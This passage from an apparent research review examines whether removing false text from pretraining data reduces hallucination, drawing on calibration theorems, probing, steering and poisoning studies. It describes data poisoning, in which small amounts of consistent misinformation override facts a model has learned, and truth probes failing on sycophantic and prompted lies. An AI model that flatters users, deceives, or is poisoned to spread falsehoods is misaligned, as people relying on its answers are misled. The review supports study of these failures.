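A critic could object that a model need not guess, since one that always says "I don't know" never states a falsehood. The 2024 theorem left out such answers, but the 2025 theorem counts them as valid and holds no matter how many of them the training text contains.

"I don't know" answers in the training text help less than one might expect. Suppose the corpus has 10,000 answers to questions about birthdays. In 3,000, the writer says "I don't know", and the other 7,000 give a correct date. If 2,000 of those dates are the only one given for that person, then M, their share of all the answers, is still 20%. A calibrated model will say "I don't know" about 30% of the time, as the writers did, and still give a wrong date about 20% of the time.

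People write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know. The author of an obituary knows the date of birth and states it, so a model that predicts obituaries learns to state a date, even for a person it has never encountered. To teach the model to abstain at the right moments, the text would need to contain "I don't know" wherever the model lacks the answer. A truth filter can't ensure this, because it checks sentences against the world, not against what a particular model has learned.

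A model that says "I don't know" whenever it should is possible, but it isn't calibrated in the sense of the theorem. Kalai and colleagues point out that anybody could build a system that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Training after pretraining can make a model less calibrated and more likely to abstain. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Kalai and Vempala add that researchers can often detect false statements a model makes up from its own probabilities or by asking it further questions, and later training can use these signals.

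Assistants still guess, and in their *Nature* paper Kalai and colleagues attribute this largely to how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on GPT-5 with 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice, then compared its answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The published scores imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. The more reliable system looks worse on accuracy, the usual measure, but a score that subtracted a point for each wrong answer rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

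These results weaken the case for filtering, but they don't rule out more truthful assistants, which are what people mostly use, because the proofs cover only calibrated base models. Changes made after pretraining are a more promising way to reduce false answers about obscure birthdays than a cleaner corpus, which helps little.

### Prompts that no true text contains

The birthday questions had true answers, but users also ask questions that rest on a mistake, and a corpus of true sentences gives a model little guidance about those. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a made-up opening, "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true ending. The best reply would be to break off and say that no such elves exist, but Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to do this if its training text contains no such retractions.

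Log loss doesn't determine how a model should continue an opening that never occurs in the corpus, because it is computed only on text that does occur there. Two predictors could have exactly the same loss even if, given such an opening about elves, one listed 15 elf names and the other denied that the elves exist.

In practice, a network generalises from similar openings. True sentences that begin "The four largest moons of Jupiter are named" continue with a list of names, so the network would probably also continue a similar prompt about elves with a list of names. Training it longer on the same text wouldn't correct this, because that text makes a list of names the likely continuation.

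How serious this is depends on the developer's filter. A filter that deletes only false assertions keeps exchanges in which one person asks why humans use ten percent of their brains and another replies that they don't. A predictor can learn from these how people reject a false premise. A filter that keeps only true statements removes these exchanges, so the predictor can't learn from them. Either way, people invent false premises faster than anyone can write corrections, so the model has to generalise from the corrections it has seen.

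### True but unrepresentative

A calibrated model matches what people write, which isn't a fair sample of what happens. Gordon and Van Durme called this *reporting bias* in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). People rarely mention what everyone takes for granted, such as that a sheep was white or that a flight landed safely.

Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 flights to an airport land normally and one makes an emergency landing. The local newspaper prints 50 sentences about the emergency and two about ordinary arrivals. Every sentence is true, so a perfect filter deletes none. After the words "The flight made", the best predictor of the newspaper's text gives "an emergency landing" a probability of 50/52, or 96%. If asked to describe a flight that isn't covered in its training text, such as yesterday's, it will probably report an emergency, and that report will nearly always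 be wrong.

Other text can correct the impression that emergencies are common. A model may learn from safety statistics in the corpus that they are rare, yet still predict one when it imitates a news story. Its answer to a question will depend on which kind of text the question more closely resembles. Deleting falsehoods would not remove this bias from the corpus. A developer would have to add the dull sentences that nobody wrote or give less weight to the dramatic ones, even though they are true.

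### Common patterns and rare exceptions

A model can also get a fact wrong even when its training text states that fact correctly more than once. In one form of this error, which researchers call *knowledge overshadowing*, a frequent pattern in the text overrides a rarer fact that departs from it. For instance, true sentences mention Australia alongside Sydney far more often than alongside Canberra, and in many countries the capital is the largest city. A model could easily name Sydney as the capital even if its corpus never contained that mistake.

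A perfect predictor would use the word "capital" to tell the cases apart. But a real network has limited capacity and training time, and learning a rare fact lowers the loss only a little. Suppose a corpus states an exception three times, and the network gives the right answer a probability of 1%. Learning the exception perfectly would lower the total loss by 3 × 4.6, or about 14. Raising the probability from 50% to 90% on a common pattern that occurs 3,000 times would lower it by about 1,760. Until the network learns the exception, it will apply the common pattern to that case too.

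This error differs from the invented birthdays because the correct answer is in the corpus and a better network could learn it. It may well become rarer as models improve. *PretrainRL* (2026) attributes factual errors to the same imbalance, which gives a falsehood a high probability and the truth a low one, and proposes correcting it by adding reinforcement learning to pretraining. Another possible remedy is to repeat the rare facts more often in the corpus. A truth filter does neither, and it keeps the sentences that produce the pattern because they are as true as the ones that state the exception.

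### When true text raises the error rate

Fine-tuning experiments suggest that true text can cause errors as well as fail to prevent them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues fine-tuned a model on questions with correct answers and varied how many of those answers the model already knew. As Kalai and colleagues summarise the result, training on unfamiliar facts can reduce hallucination at first and then increase it. A likely explanation is that, along with the facts, the model learns to answer confidently about things it doesn't know.

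*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) extended this to longer answers. The researchers fine-tuned three models of about seven billion parameters to write biographies, plot summaries or definitions of medical terms. Some versions trained on text from Wikipedia, which the researchers treated as entirely correct. Others trained on the model's own writing, after one of two filters had removed doubtful claims. The external filter kept claims that the Wikipedia text supported, and the internal filter kept claims that a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, predicted were correct. The researchers kept the training texts to similar lengths because longer answers tend to contain more errors.

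They then tested the models on new people, plots and terms. The table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported:

| Task and model | No fine-tuning | Wikipedia text | Own text, external filter | Own text, internal filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Biographies, Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Biographies, Llama 2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
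| Plots, Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots, Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots, Llama 2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical terms, Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical terms, Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical terms, Llama 2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text made two of the nine models less accurate than they were without fine-tuning. Llama 2's accuracy on plots fell from 47.4% to 25.8%. Accuracy rose in the other seven cases, but the fine-tuned models also wrote much less. Mistral's biographies shrank from an average of 63 claims to 10, so some of the improvement may come from writing less. Comparing the fine-tuned models with each other is fairer, and those trained on Wikipedia text were the least accurate in every case, although it was the most accurate of the three training texts.

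Removing false claims did help. The researchers also trained models on claims picked at random from the models' own writing, errors included, and the external filter, a small-scale truth filter, beat this random selection in all nine cases. But the random selection still beat Wikipedia text in six of the nine, because keeping to things the model already knew also helped. Accurate text from outside offered only the advantage of having fewer false claims. One weakness of the study is that it scored claims against a single Wikipedia text, so a true claim that the text didn't mention would count as an error.

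Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, worked with a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and 3,468 ordinary requests with answers written by people. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, removes from those answers whatever the model doesn't already know:

1. A second model splits each answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual one.
2. The base model answers every question twice.
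3. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. The second model rewrites the original answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

About 79% of the factual claims passed. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on the result and compared it with versions trained on other data. One of these, FLAME, uses answers that the base model wrote itself, with no check for accuracy. Another, Evidence Rewrite, starts from the model's own answers too but keeps only claims that Wikipedia supports. Each model then wrote 500 biographies and described 500 other subjects:

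| Training answers | Supported claims, biographies | Supported claims, other subjects | Refusals, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 36.0% | 76.6% | 4 |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 73.0% | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 80.1% | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 84.2% | 252 |

Checking for truth again helped, as the step from FLAME to Evidence Rewrite shows. Removing unfamiliar claims helped more, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two methods also used different source texts and rewriting models. Becker and colleagues report that the effect also appeared when they varied only the share of known claims in the data.

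The model trained with Recall Rewrite refused to write half of the biographies, and its supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. But its unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to about 2,000, if we work backwards from the percentages. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary version had invented details. The researchers describe the result as a more cautious policy and don't claim that the model knows more.

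A developer can't simply apply this lesson to pretraining, because every fact is unfamiliar at the start and a filter that removed unfamiliar facts would leave nothing to learn. Fine-tuning also uses far less text, so a model may see a new fact too rarely to learn it but often enough to pick up the habit of stating facts it hasn't learned. The experiments do show that, at least in fine-tuning, a true sentence can be bad training text for a model that hasn't already learned the fact, even if it is good training text for a model that has.

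## What does a predictor learn from false text?

A model may learn to distinguish true statements from false ones partly because its training text contains both. Someone who makes one false claim is likely to make others, so a model that detects the first claim is false can better predict what comes next. If so, filtering out false text also removes some of the training signal for learning the distinction.

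### Falsehoods that cluster

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, use the term *truth co-occurrence hypothesis* for the idea that true statements tend to appear alongside true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. If a page claims that the moon landing was a hoax, a predictor that represents the claim as false can assign a higher probability to the writer going on to call the Earth flat.

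To check the hypothesis, the researchers used a collection of articles in which annotators had labelled events as certain, possible or certainly false. Of the 71,274 events labelled certain or certainly false, 2.09% were certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

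This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the labels don't measure whether an article's claims are true. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the labels in *MAVEN-FACT*, say that annotators judged each event from the text alone and ignored outside knowledge. An event is therefore "certainly false" if the article presents it as not having happened. "The expected attack never came" contains such an event even if the sentence is true, while a hoax that reports ten invented events as fact contains none. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but they come from Wikipedia (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*). The figures show that articles that deny one event tend to deny others. False claims may well cluster too, but these counts don't test that.

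### A world of four-word texts

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial corpus in which falsehoods cluster by design. Each text is a sequence x, y, x′, y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". Every subject has one correct attribute, written g(x). A program produces each text as follows:

1. Pick two subjects, x and x′, at random.
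2. With probability ρ, make the text true by setting y = g(x) and y′ = g(x′).
3. Otherwise, draw both y and y′ at random from the list of attributes.

One random choice determines whether both halves are true, so the first half contains information about the second. After "capital of France, Rome", a good predictor should stop relying on memorised facts.

To see how much this helps, compare two predictors that have both memorised every correct attribute. One ignores the first half of the text and gives g(x′) a probability of about ρ, spreading the rest evenly over all A attributes. The other checks whether y = g(x). If it does, this predictor gives g(x′) a probability of nearly 1, and if not, it gives every attribute 1/A. When A is large, their losses on y′, in bits, are:

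| Text | Share of texts | Ignores first half | Checks first half | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | ρ | −log₂ ρ | 0 | −log₂ ρ |
| False | 1 − ρ | log₂ A − log₂(1 − ρ) | log₂ A | −log₂(1 − ρ) |

The average saving is each saving multiplied by its share:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the *binary entropy* of ρ, which measures how uncertain we are about a yes-or-no outcome that has probability ρ. The formula is exact only as A goes to infinity, but with 512 attributes and ρ = 0.5 it is already within about 0.02 bits. (One bit is 0.69 in the natural-logarithm units used earlier.)

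| Share of true texts, ρ | Average saving in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 |

A filter that raised the share of true texts from 90% to 99% would reduce the benefit of tracking truth by about five sixths, and a perfect filter would eliminate it. At 99%, tracking truth still saves 6.6 bits on each false text, but only one text in a hundred is false.

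### How the network makes the check

The simplest network that Ravfogel and colleagues studied has one layer and gives fixed, equal weight to every earlier position. After training, it adds up contributions from the words it has read. The subject x adds a component for its correct attribute and subtracts one for itself. The attribute y adds a component for the subject it belongs to and subtracts one for itself. These contributions largely cancel when y is the correct attribute of x, so the resulting vector is shorter than when y is incorrect.

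A standard step called *normalisation* then rescales all vectors to the same length. This magnifies shorter vectors more, including the part that points to g(x′), so the network assigns a higher probability to its memorised answer after a true first half than after a false one. Normalisation also leaves true and false texts on opposite sides of a flat boundary, so a simple probe can distinguish them.

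When the researchers trained every part of the network, including the attention weights, it learned in two stages. With 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of text, and then predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first half was false. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, a probe suddenly began to distinguish true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the memorised answer after a false first half.

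### When every training text is true

Ravfogel and colleagues found that the simplest network, even when trained only on true texts (ρ = 1), separated true from false texts and was less confident after a false first half. The entropy calculation suggests that such training does not reward learning the difference. But according to their mathematical analysis, training on true texts alone still produces the same cancelling contributions, so a mismatch leaves a longer vector.

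The version with trained attention showed no such separation at ρ = 1. In a corpus of true texts, x and y don't help the network predict y′, so it learns to ignore them and attend to x′. It then has no information about whether the first half was true. Language models also have trained attention, so this version resembles them more closely in that respect. But earlier sentences in real text also reveal the topic, the date and the speaker, so a language model would predict worse if it ignored them. Neither result establishes what a language model would learn from a perfectly filtered corpus.

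A realistic filter wouldn't reach ρ = 1. The imaginary judge discussed earlier, which was right 95% of the time, left about one false claim in a thousand. With a similar proportion of false text (ρ = 0.999), the network with trained attention still learned the distinction, though it took longer. If language models behave like this network, such a filter would delay the learning rather than prevent it. However, the false texts in the toy corpus are false throughout, whereas the errors that a filter misses may be scattered among true sentences, where they are less useful for predicting what comes next.

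It is also debatable whether the network trained only on true texts fails. Ravfogel and colleagues say it does because it predicts false texts badly, but after "capital of France, Rome", it still gives the correct attribute for the next subject, as a truthful assistant should. The network that tracks truth is more likely to follow one falsehood with another, but it has an internal signal that the first statement was wrong, which later training could use to make it correct a user's mistake.

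### Tests on language models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in the language model Llama 3 8B, using sentences about which languages people speak. The model gave the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two other sentences of this kind when those sentences were false than when they were true. A probe on the model's middle and later layers could also tell true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy.

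The researchers then changed the model's internal activity directly, a technique called *steering*. They averaged the activity separately over true and false sentences, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages while the model was processing a new sentence. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. The internal signal therefore affects the model's output, at least on this narrow set of facts.

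Pythia, whose developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, let them see when the signal appeared. They gave the version with 6.9 billion parameters groups of four factual statements, with the earlier ones either all true or all false. In the table, a probe score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the extra entropy, or uncertainty, in the model's prediction after false statements compared with true ones:

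| Training step | Correct completions | Probe score | Extra entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.005 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.518 |

Memorisation rose fastest early on, and the extra entropy kept growing after memorisation had slowed. But the stages overlapped much more than in the toy network, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation created the signal in Pythia. They present their mechanism as one possible route, probably not the only one.

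These tests show that language models behave as the hypothesis predicts, but not that false training text caused the behaviour, since nobody retrained Llama or Pythia without that text. In their closest test of causation, the researchers trained small networks on pairs of simple English sentences that were either both true or both false. When 99% of the pairs were true, these networks also memorised the facts first and learned to separate true from false later.

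### Truthful and untruthful personas

An earlier account of the same idea focuses on who wrote the text. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that a model groups similar sources, and they call a group's shared character a *persona*. The BBC and the *New York Times*, for example, have a similar style and agree on many facts. A model that recognises a truthful persona could expect a source to be right about vaccines because similar sources are right about other things.

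They tested the idea on Alpaca, a small assistant developed at Stanford, using the TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions. A probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer a question truthfully, based on its internal activity while it read the question. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4%, according to an automatic judge. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers reduced it to 9.8%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't help.

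Alpaca couldn't have learned the test answers from the training questions, so it must have picked up something more general. It may have learned to say "no" more often rather than to adopt a truthful persona, since many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption and a model can raise its score that way. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error.

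An experiment with artificial arithmetic tested the role of the training text more directly. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, and each equation named the "agent" that produced it. In one corpus, some agents used the true meanings in nearly every equation, while another agent nearly always used the false ones. In a second corpus, the main agents were each truthful about only two of the four operators, with little overlap in which two.

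The next test used agents whose equations in the training data covered only three of the four operators. When trained on the first corpus, the model predicted that an agent that was truthful about three operators would be truthful about the fourth. When trained on the second, it predicted that the same agent would get the fourth wrong, because the most similar agent in that corpus had done so. The experiment shows that the distribution of false equations among sources matters. Because both corpora contained false equations, it doesn't show what a model would learn from a corpus without them.

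Probes on the model trained on the first corpus could recover both the true and the false answer to an equation, regardless of which agent the equation named. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and then selects one based on the agent. If language models do the same, a model could still compute the right answer when it repeats a myth, and fine-tuning would only need to change which answer it selects.

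### One kind of truth or several?

If a model had a single internal signal for truth, developers could monitor it or use it to steer the model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have several, some of which work across many subjects and others in only one. They trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama 3.3, using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction.

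A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55, close to guessing, on two kinds of lie. In one, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on all the data together worked well on every kind, which suggests that a general signal exists but is easy to miss.

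Part of the separation arises after pretraining. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of statement, all but the ethical ones, scored 0.74 on flattering lies in the 70-billion-parameter base model but only 0.62 in the assistant. Filtering pretraining data can't directly control this change. Steering had only small effects. In a smaller Llama model, steering with most of the subject-specific signals slightly increased the preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering with the general signal slightly reduced it. So steering with a signal that indicates whether a statement is true doesn't always make a model more truthful.

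### True or merely common?

The probes trained on empirical facts also worked on fiction, so they classified "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. That is reasonable if we read the sentence as a claim about *The Lord of the Rings*. But the probes may instead be detecting agreement with what people usually write about a subject, whether or not the subject exists.

Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their toy world, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. By that definition, the ten-percent myth would count as true in the earlier corpus, which has 70 copies of the myth and 30 of the truth. Even with both versions in the corpus, a network of this kind would memorise the myth and treat the correct sentence as a mismatch, so it would predict more falsehoods after the correct sentence than after the myth.

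Personas could help because they let a model use more than a claim's frequency. If the 30 writers who are right about brains are also right about vaccines, capitals and the boiling point of water, a model can associate their claim with reliable sources, even though most of the corpus disagrees. Alpaca's improvement on TruthfulQA, which targets popular errors, is some evidence for this. But Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as whatever agrees with most experts in a field. A model that learned to imitate reliable sources in 1984 would probably have produced text attributing ulcers to stress.

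### Toxic text as a comparison

The best evidence that unwanted text can make a model easier to improve comes from research on toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained a series of one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of cleaned web text, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic and scored the results with an automatic tool.

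The researchers' explanation starts from the fact that a network with more concepts than dimensions has to represent some of them in overlapping directions. When they gave a tiny network more examples of a rare kind of sequence, the direction representing that kind overlapped less with the others. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model that has seen more of it should be easier to steer away from it without disturbing much else.

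The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts with the one trained with 10%. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from a set of prompts called ToxiGen. The loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a higher loss means that the treatment did more damage to the model's general ability:

| Treatment | Toxicity, 0% 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 0% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
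| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Training on human-style preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. With every treatment in the table, it was less toxic. A second set of prompts gave the same pattern. For steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan data. Steered models trained on more than that were more toxic, but still less toxic than the steered clean model. The toxic text did little to improve the results of ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, and strong steering reduced general ability more in the model trained on 4chan than in the clean model.

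Models represent both falsehood and toxicity internally, and developers can use either representation to steer a model's output. Researchers first used this kind of steering to make models more truthful. Training a model on false claims might therefore make its representation of falsehood more distinct, which would make it easier to steer the model away from falsehood. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and they left other kinds of unwanted text to future work.

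Unlike falsehood, toxicity usually shows in the words themselves, so a tool can score a sentence for toxicity without knowing whether it is true. A false date in an obituary looks just like a true one. 4chan posts also have a recognisable style, which makes them easy to group, while many false claims appear in otherwise reliable text. A model trained on 4chan is therefore more like one trained on a conspiracy forum than one trained on an encyclopedia with mistakes.

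Suppressing toxicity also requires less knowledge than correcting falsehoods. A model can avoid an insult by saying almost anything else, but to replace the ten-percent myth it must produce the correct fact or output "I don't know". If people repeat the myth often enough, the model may learn to represent it as true. Steering the model towards what it represents as true could make it repeat the myth more often.

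The starting point differs too. Li and colleagues compared 4chan posts with text that earlier filters had already cleared of most toxicity. No one has a web corpus similarly cleared of falsehoods, and an ordinary one may already contain more than enough of them for a model to learn to tell true text from false. The toxicity result gives developers a reason to test before deleting false text, but no reason to add more.

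## Which falsehoods in the training text do the damage?

A false claim that many pages repeat in the same form (a *coherent falsehood*) is likely to do more damage than the same number of unrelated mistakes. Suppose "The capital of Australia is" appears 100 times in a corpus, followed by Canberra 40 times and by a wrong city 60 times. If all 60 errors say Sydney, the best predictor gives Sydney a probability of 60%, so a model that always picks the most likely continuation will answer Sydney. If the errors are spread evenly over 20 cities, each wrong city gets only 3%, and the same model will answer Canberra.

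Deleting half of the errors corrects the model in the first case, because the 40 copies of Canberra then outnumber the remaining 30 of Sydney. In the second case, where the errors are scattered, the model was already right before filtering. Filtering would still help a model that picks words in proportion to their probabilities, since its error rate would fall from 60% to 43% in either corpus.

This arithmetic assumes that a model only copies how often each answer appears in its training text. A real network might give correct answers more often than they appear there, perhaps because they are more consistent with each other than errors are. Filtering would then matter less, at least for the kinds of error that training already makes the network less likely to repeat.

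### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) looked for such a preference by training small networks from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one corpus, every incorrect solution contained a random error. In another, all the incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, as if a pupil had made the same sign mistake in every equation.

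Researchers usually measure a network's preference by comparing the probabilities it gives to the correct solution and one incorrect solution. This exaggerates the preference when an error can take several forms. Suppose there are 12 possible errors, about the average in this corpus, and a network has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong. It gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution is then more probable than any single wrong one, even though the network is only copying frequencies.

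Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ)]

A network that copies frequencies scores 50% on this measure, regardless of how many forms the errors take. The table gives the results, with the usual pairwise measure for comparison:

| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won by the correct solution | Random errors: correct solution's share | One false rule: correct solution's share |
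|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest network favoured correct solutions, but only by 9 points over the 50% that copying would give. The pairwise measure puts the advantage at 37 points. On a second corpus, a network of the same size gave nearly the same share, 59.4%, and the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters.

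Small networks give some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in their training text, so the low shares for the smaller networks don't mean that they were biased toward errors. On a related corpus with no errors, the smallest network gave the correct solution a share of 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

No network favored true solutions over false ones that followed a single rule. The shares in the last column are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the largest network's share was 49.3%.

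When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the networks usually followed it. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were. When the errors were random, the correct solution kept some of its advantage even when outnumbered. With four random errors for every correct solution in the corpus, the correct solution's share was 36%, compared with the 20% expected from copying the corpus frequencies.

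The difference also affected the networks' written answers. When the networks always chose the most likely continuation, the largest one solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors but only 35.5% after training with false rules. As in the capital example, we would expect such a gap even if neither network is biased toward the truth, because random errors spread their probability across many wrong answers.

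### False rules that a model can learn

The word "compression" in Krestnikov's title refers to a proposed explanation, that training might favour whichever set of answers is simpler to store. A network can store the rules of arithmetic compactly, but it has to memorise random errors one at a time. The latest version of the paper no longer claims to have shown that this explanation is correct. In one of the experiments behind the claim, replacing a single false rule with two raised the proportion of pairs won by the correct solution from 47% to 79%. But the correct solution's share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the second rule had only split the probability given to false solutions.

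A newer experiment varied how easily a network could predict which error it would see. Krestnikov trained networks with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters on arithmetic problems, half of them with wrong answers. The corpora differed in how they chose the wrong answer:

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By one false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
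| From a table, using the last digit of a number in the problem | 43.1–44.7% |
| No wrong answers | 96.4–99.0% |

When the network could learn the pattern behind the errors, the correct answer lost its advantage. But the result in the third row is hard to interpret. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still more likely than the wrong answer the pattern produces, with 65% of their combined probability. Its overall share was low because other wrong answers also received some probability. The network may have shifted towards the false pattern, or may only have been less sure of its arithmetic, and Krestnikov couldn't determine which.

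One result doesn't fit the general pattern. When the false rule added the same number to the first multiplication in each problem and left the rest of the working correct, the largest network in the original series gave correct solutions a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. So we can't tell from repetition alone whether training will discount an error.

These are small networks trained on formal mathematics, and a typical web corpus isn't half false. The corpora also lacked the named or recognisable sources that could help a larger model tell reliable text from unreliable text. Another test paired Wikipedia paragraphs with copies in which a program had consistently replaced names, for example changing every "France" to "Japan". The networks preferred the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so the lack of preference also occurs outside mathematics.

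Some popular falsehoods are more like a learnable pattern than random errors. Someone who knows a conspiracy theory can often predict what its followers will say about a new event. A model can learn to make the same predictions, which would reduce its log loss even on pages it has never seen.

Research on meaningless text adds slight further evidence that unpatterned errors are less of a worry. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) found that adding 5% random noise to a corpus raised the loss by only 0.2%, and that training didn't collapse even with 20% noise. But random noise contains no claims, and a small change in average loss could hide a large change in answers about one subject.

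### How much false text is enough?

By one measure, very little false text is needed to do damage. Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that a model became more likely to produce medically harmful text when medical misinformation made up 0.001% of its training tokens, or one in 100,000, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review of security in health systems.

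A small share of a corpus can be a large share of its text about a particular subject. Suppose a corpus has one billion tokens, of which 20,000 accurately describe a rare treatment. Adding 10,000 tokens of misinformation about the treatment raises the false share of the corpus by only about 0.001 percentage points, but a third of the text about the treatment is now false. What a predictor learns to write about the treatment depends mainly on that one-third share.

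Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the second proportion directly. They took four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and continued their pretraining on text about a small set of well-known facts. Each false passage about a fact gave the same wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France. When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. With equal numbers of true and false passages, they did so 27% to 33% of the time, and with 90% or more false passages, over 55% of the time. (The abstract suggests that the figure exceeded 55% even with equal numbers, but the detailed results don't support this.)

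The models' original pretraining text presumably contained the correct answers many times, but this earlier exposure gave only limited protection. The models also didn't become much more hesitant as the share of falsehoods rose. False answers replaced true ones, while the proportion matching neither version stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. Answers about common facts, such as which animal runs fastest, changed more readily than answers about some specialised ones.

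This training text contained only the chosen facts, so the percentages can't be read as shares of a web corpus. A model trained on ordinary text would also see a lot of unrelated material between repetitions. The experiment does suggest that developers should count how many passages support each version of a claim, since a corpus that is almost entirely true can still be mostly false about one subject. Churina and colleagues also found that measures of general alignment stayed largely stable while the chosen facts changed, so a developer who checked only those measures might miss the damage.

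Training on a falsehood may also weaken a model's general ability to distinguish true from false, though the evidence is ambiguous. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an experiment posted on an online forum, fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on AI-written documents. There were 40,000 to 80,000 documents for each of three false ideas, one of which was that bakers should put frozen butter in cake batter. A probe of the larger model's internal activity had originally given true statements an average score of 0.90 and false ones 0.02:

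| Fine-tuning text, 8-billion-parameter model | Gap between true and false statements |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| False cake instructions | 0.78 |
| False discovery of a dwarf planet | 0.73 |
| False claim that mathematical results depend on location | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking conversations | 0.88 |
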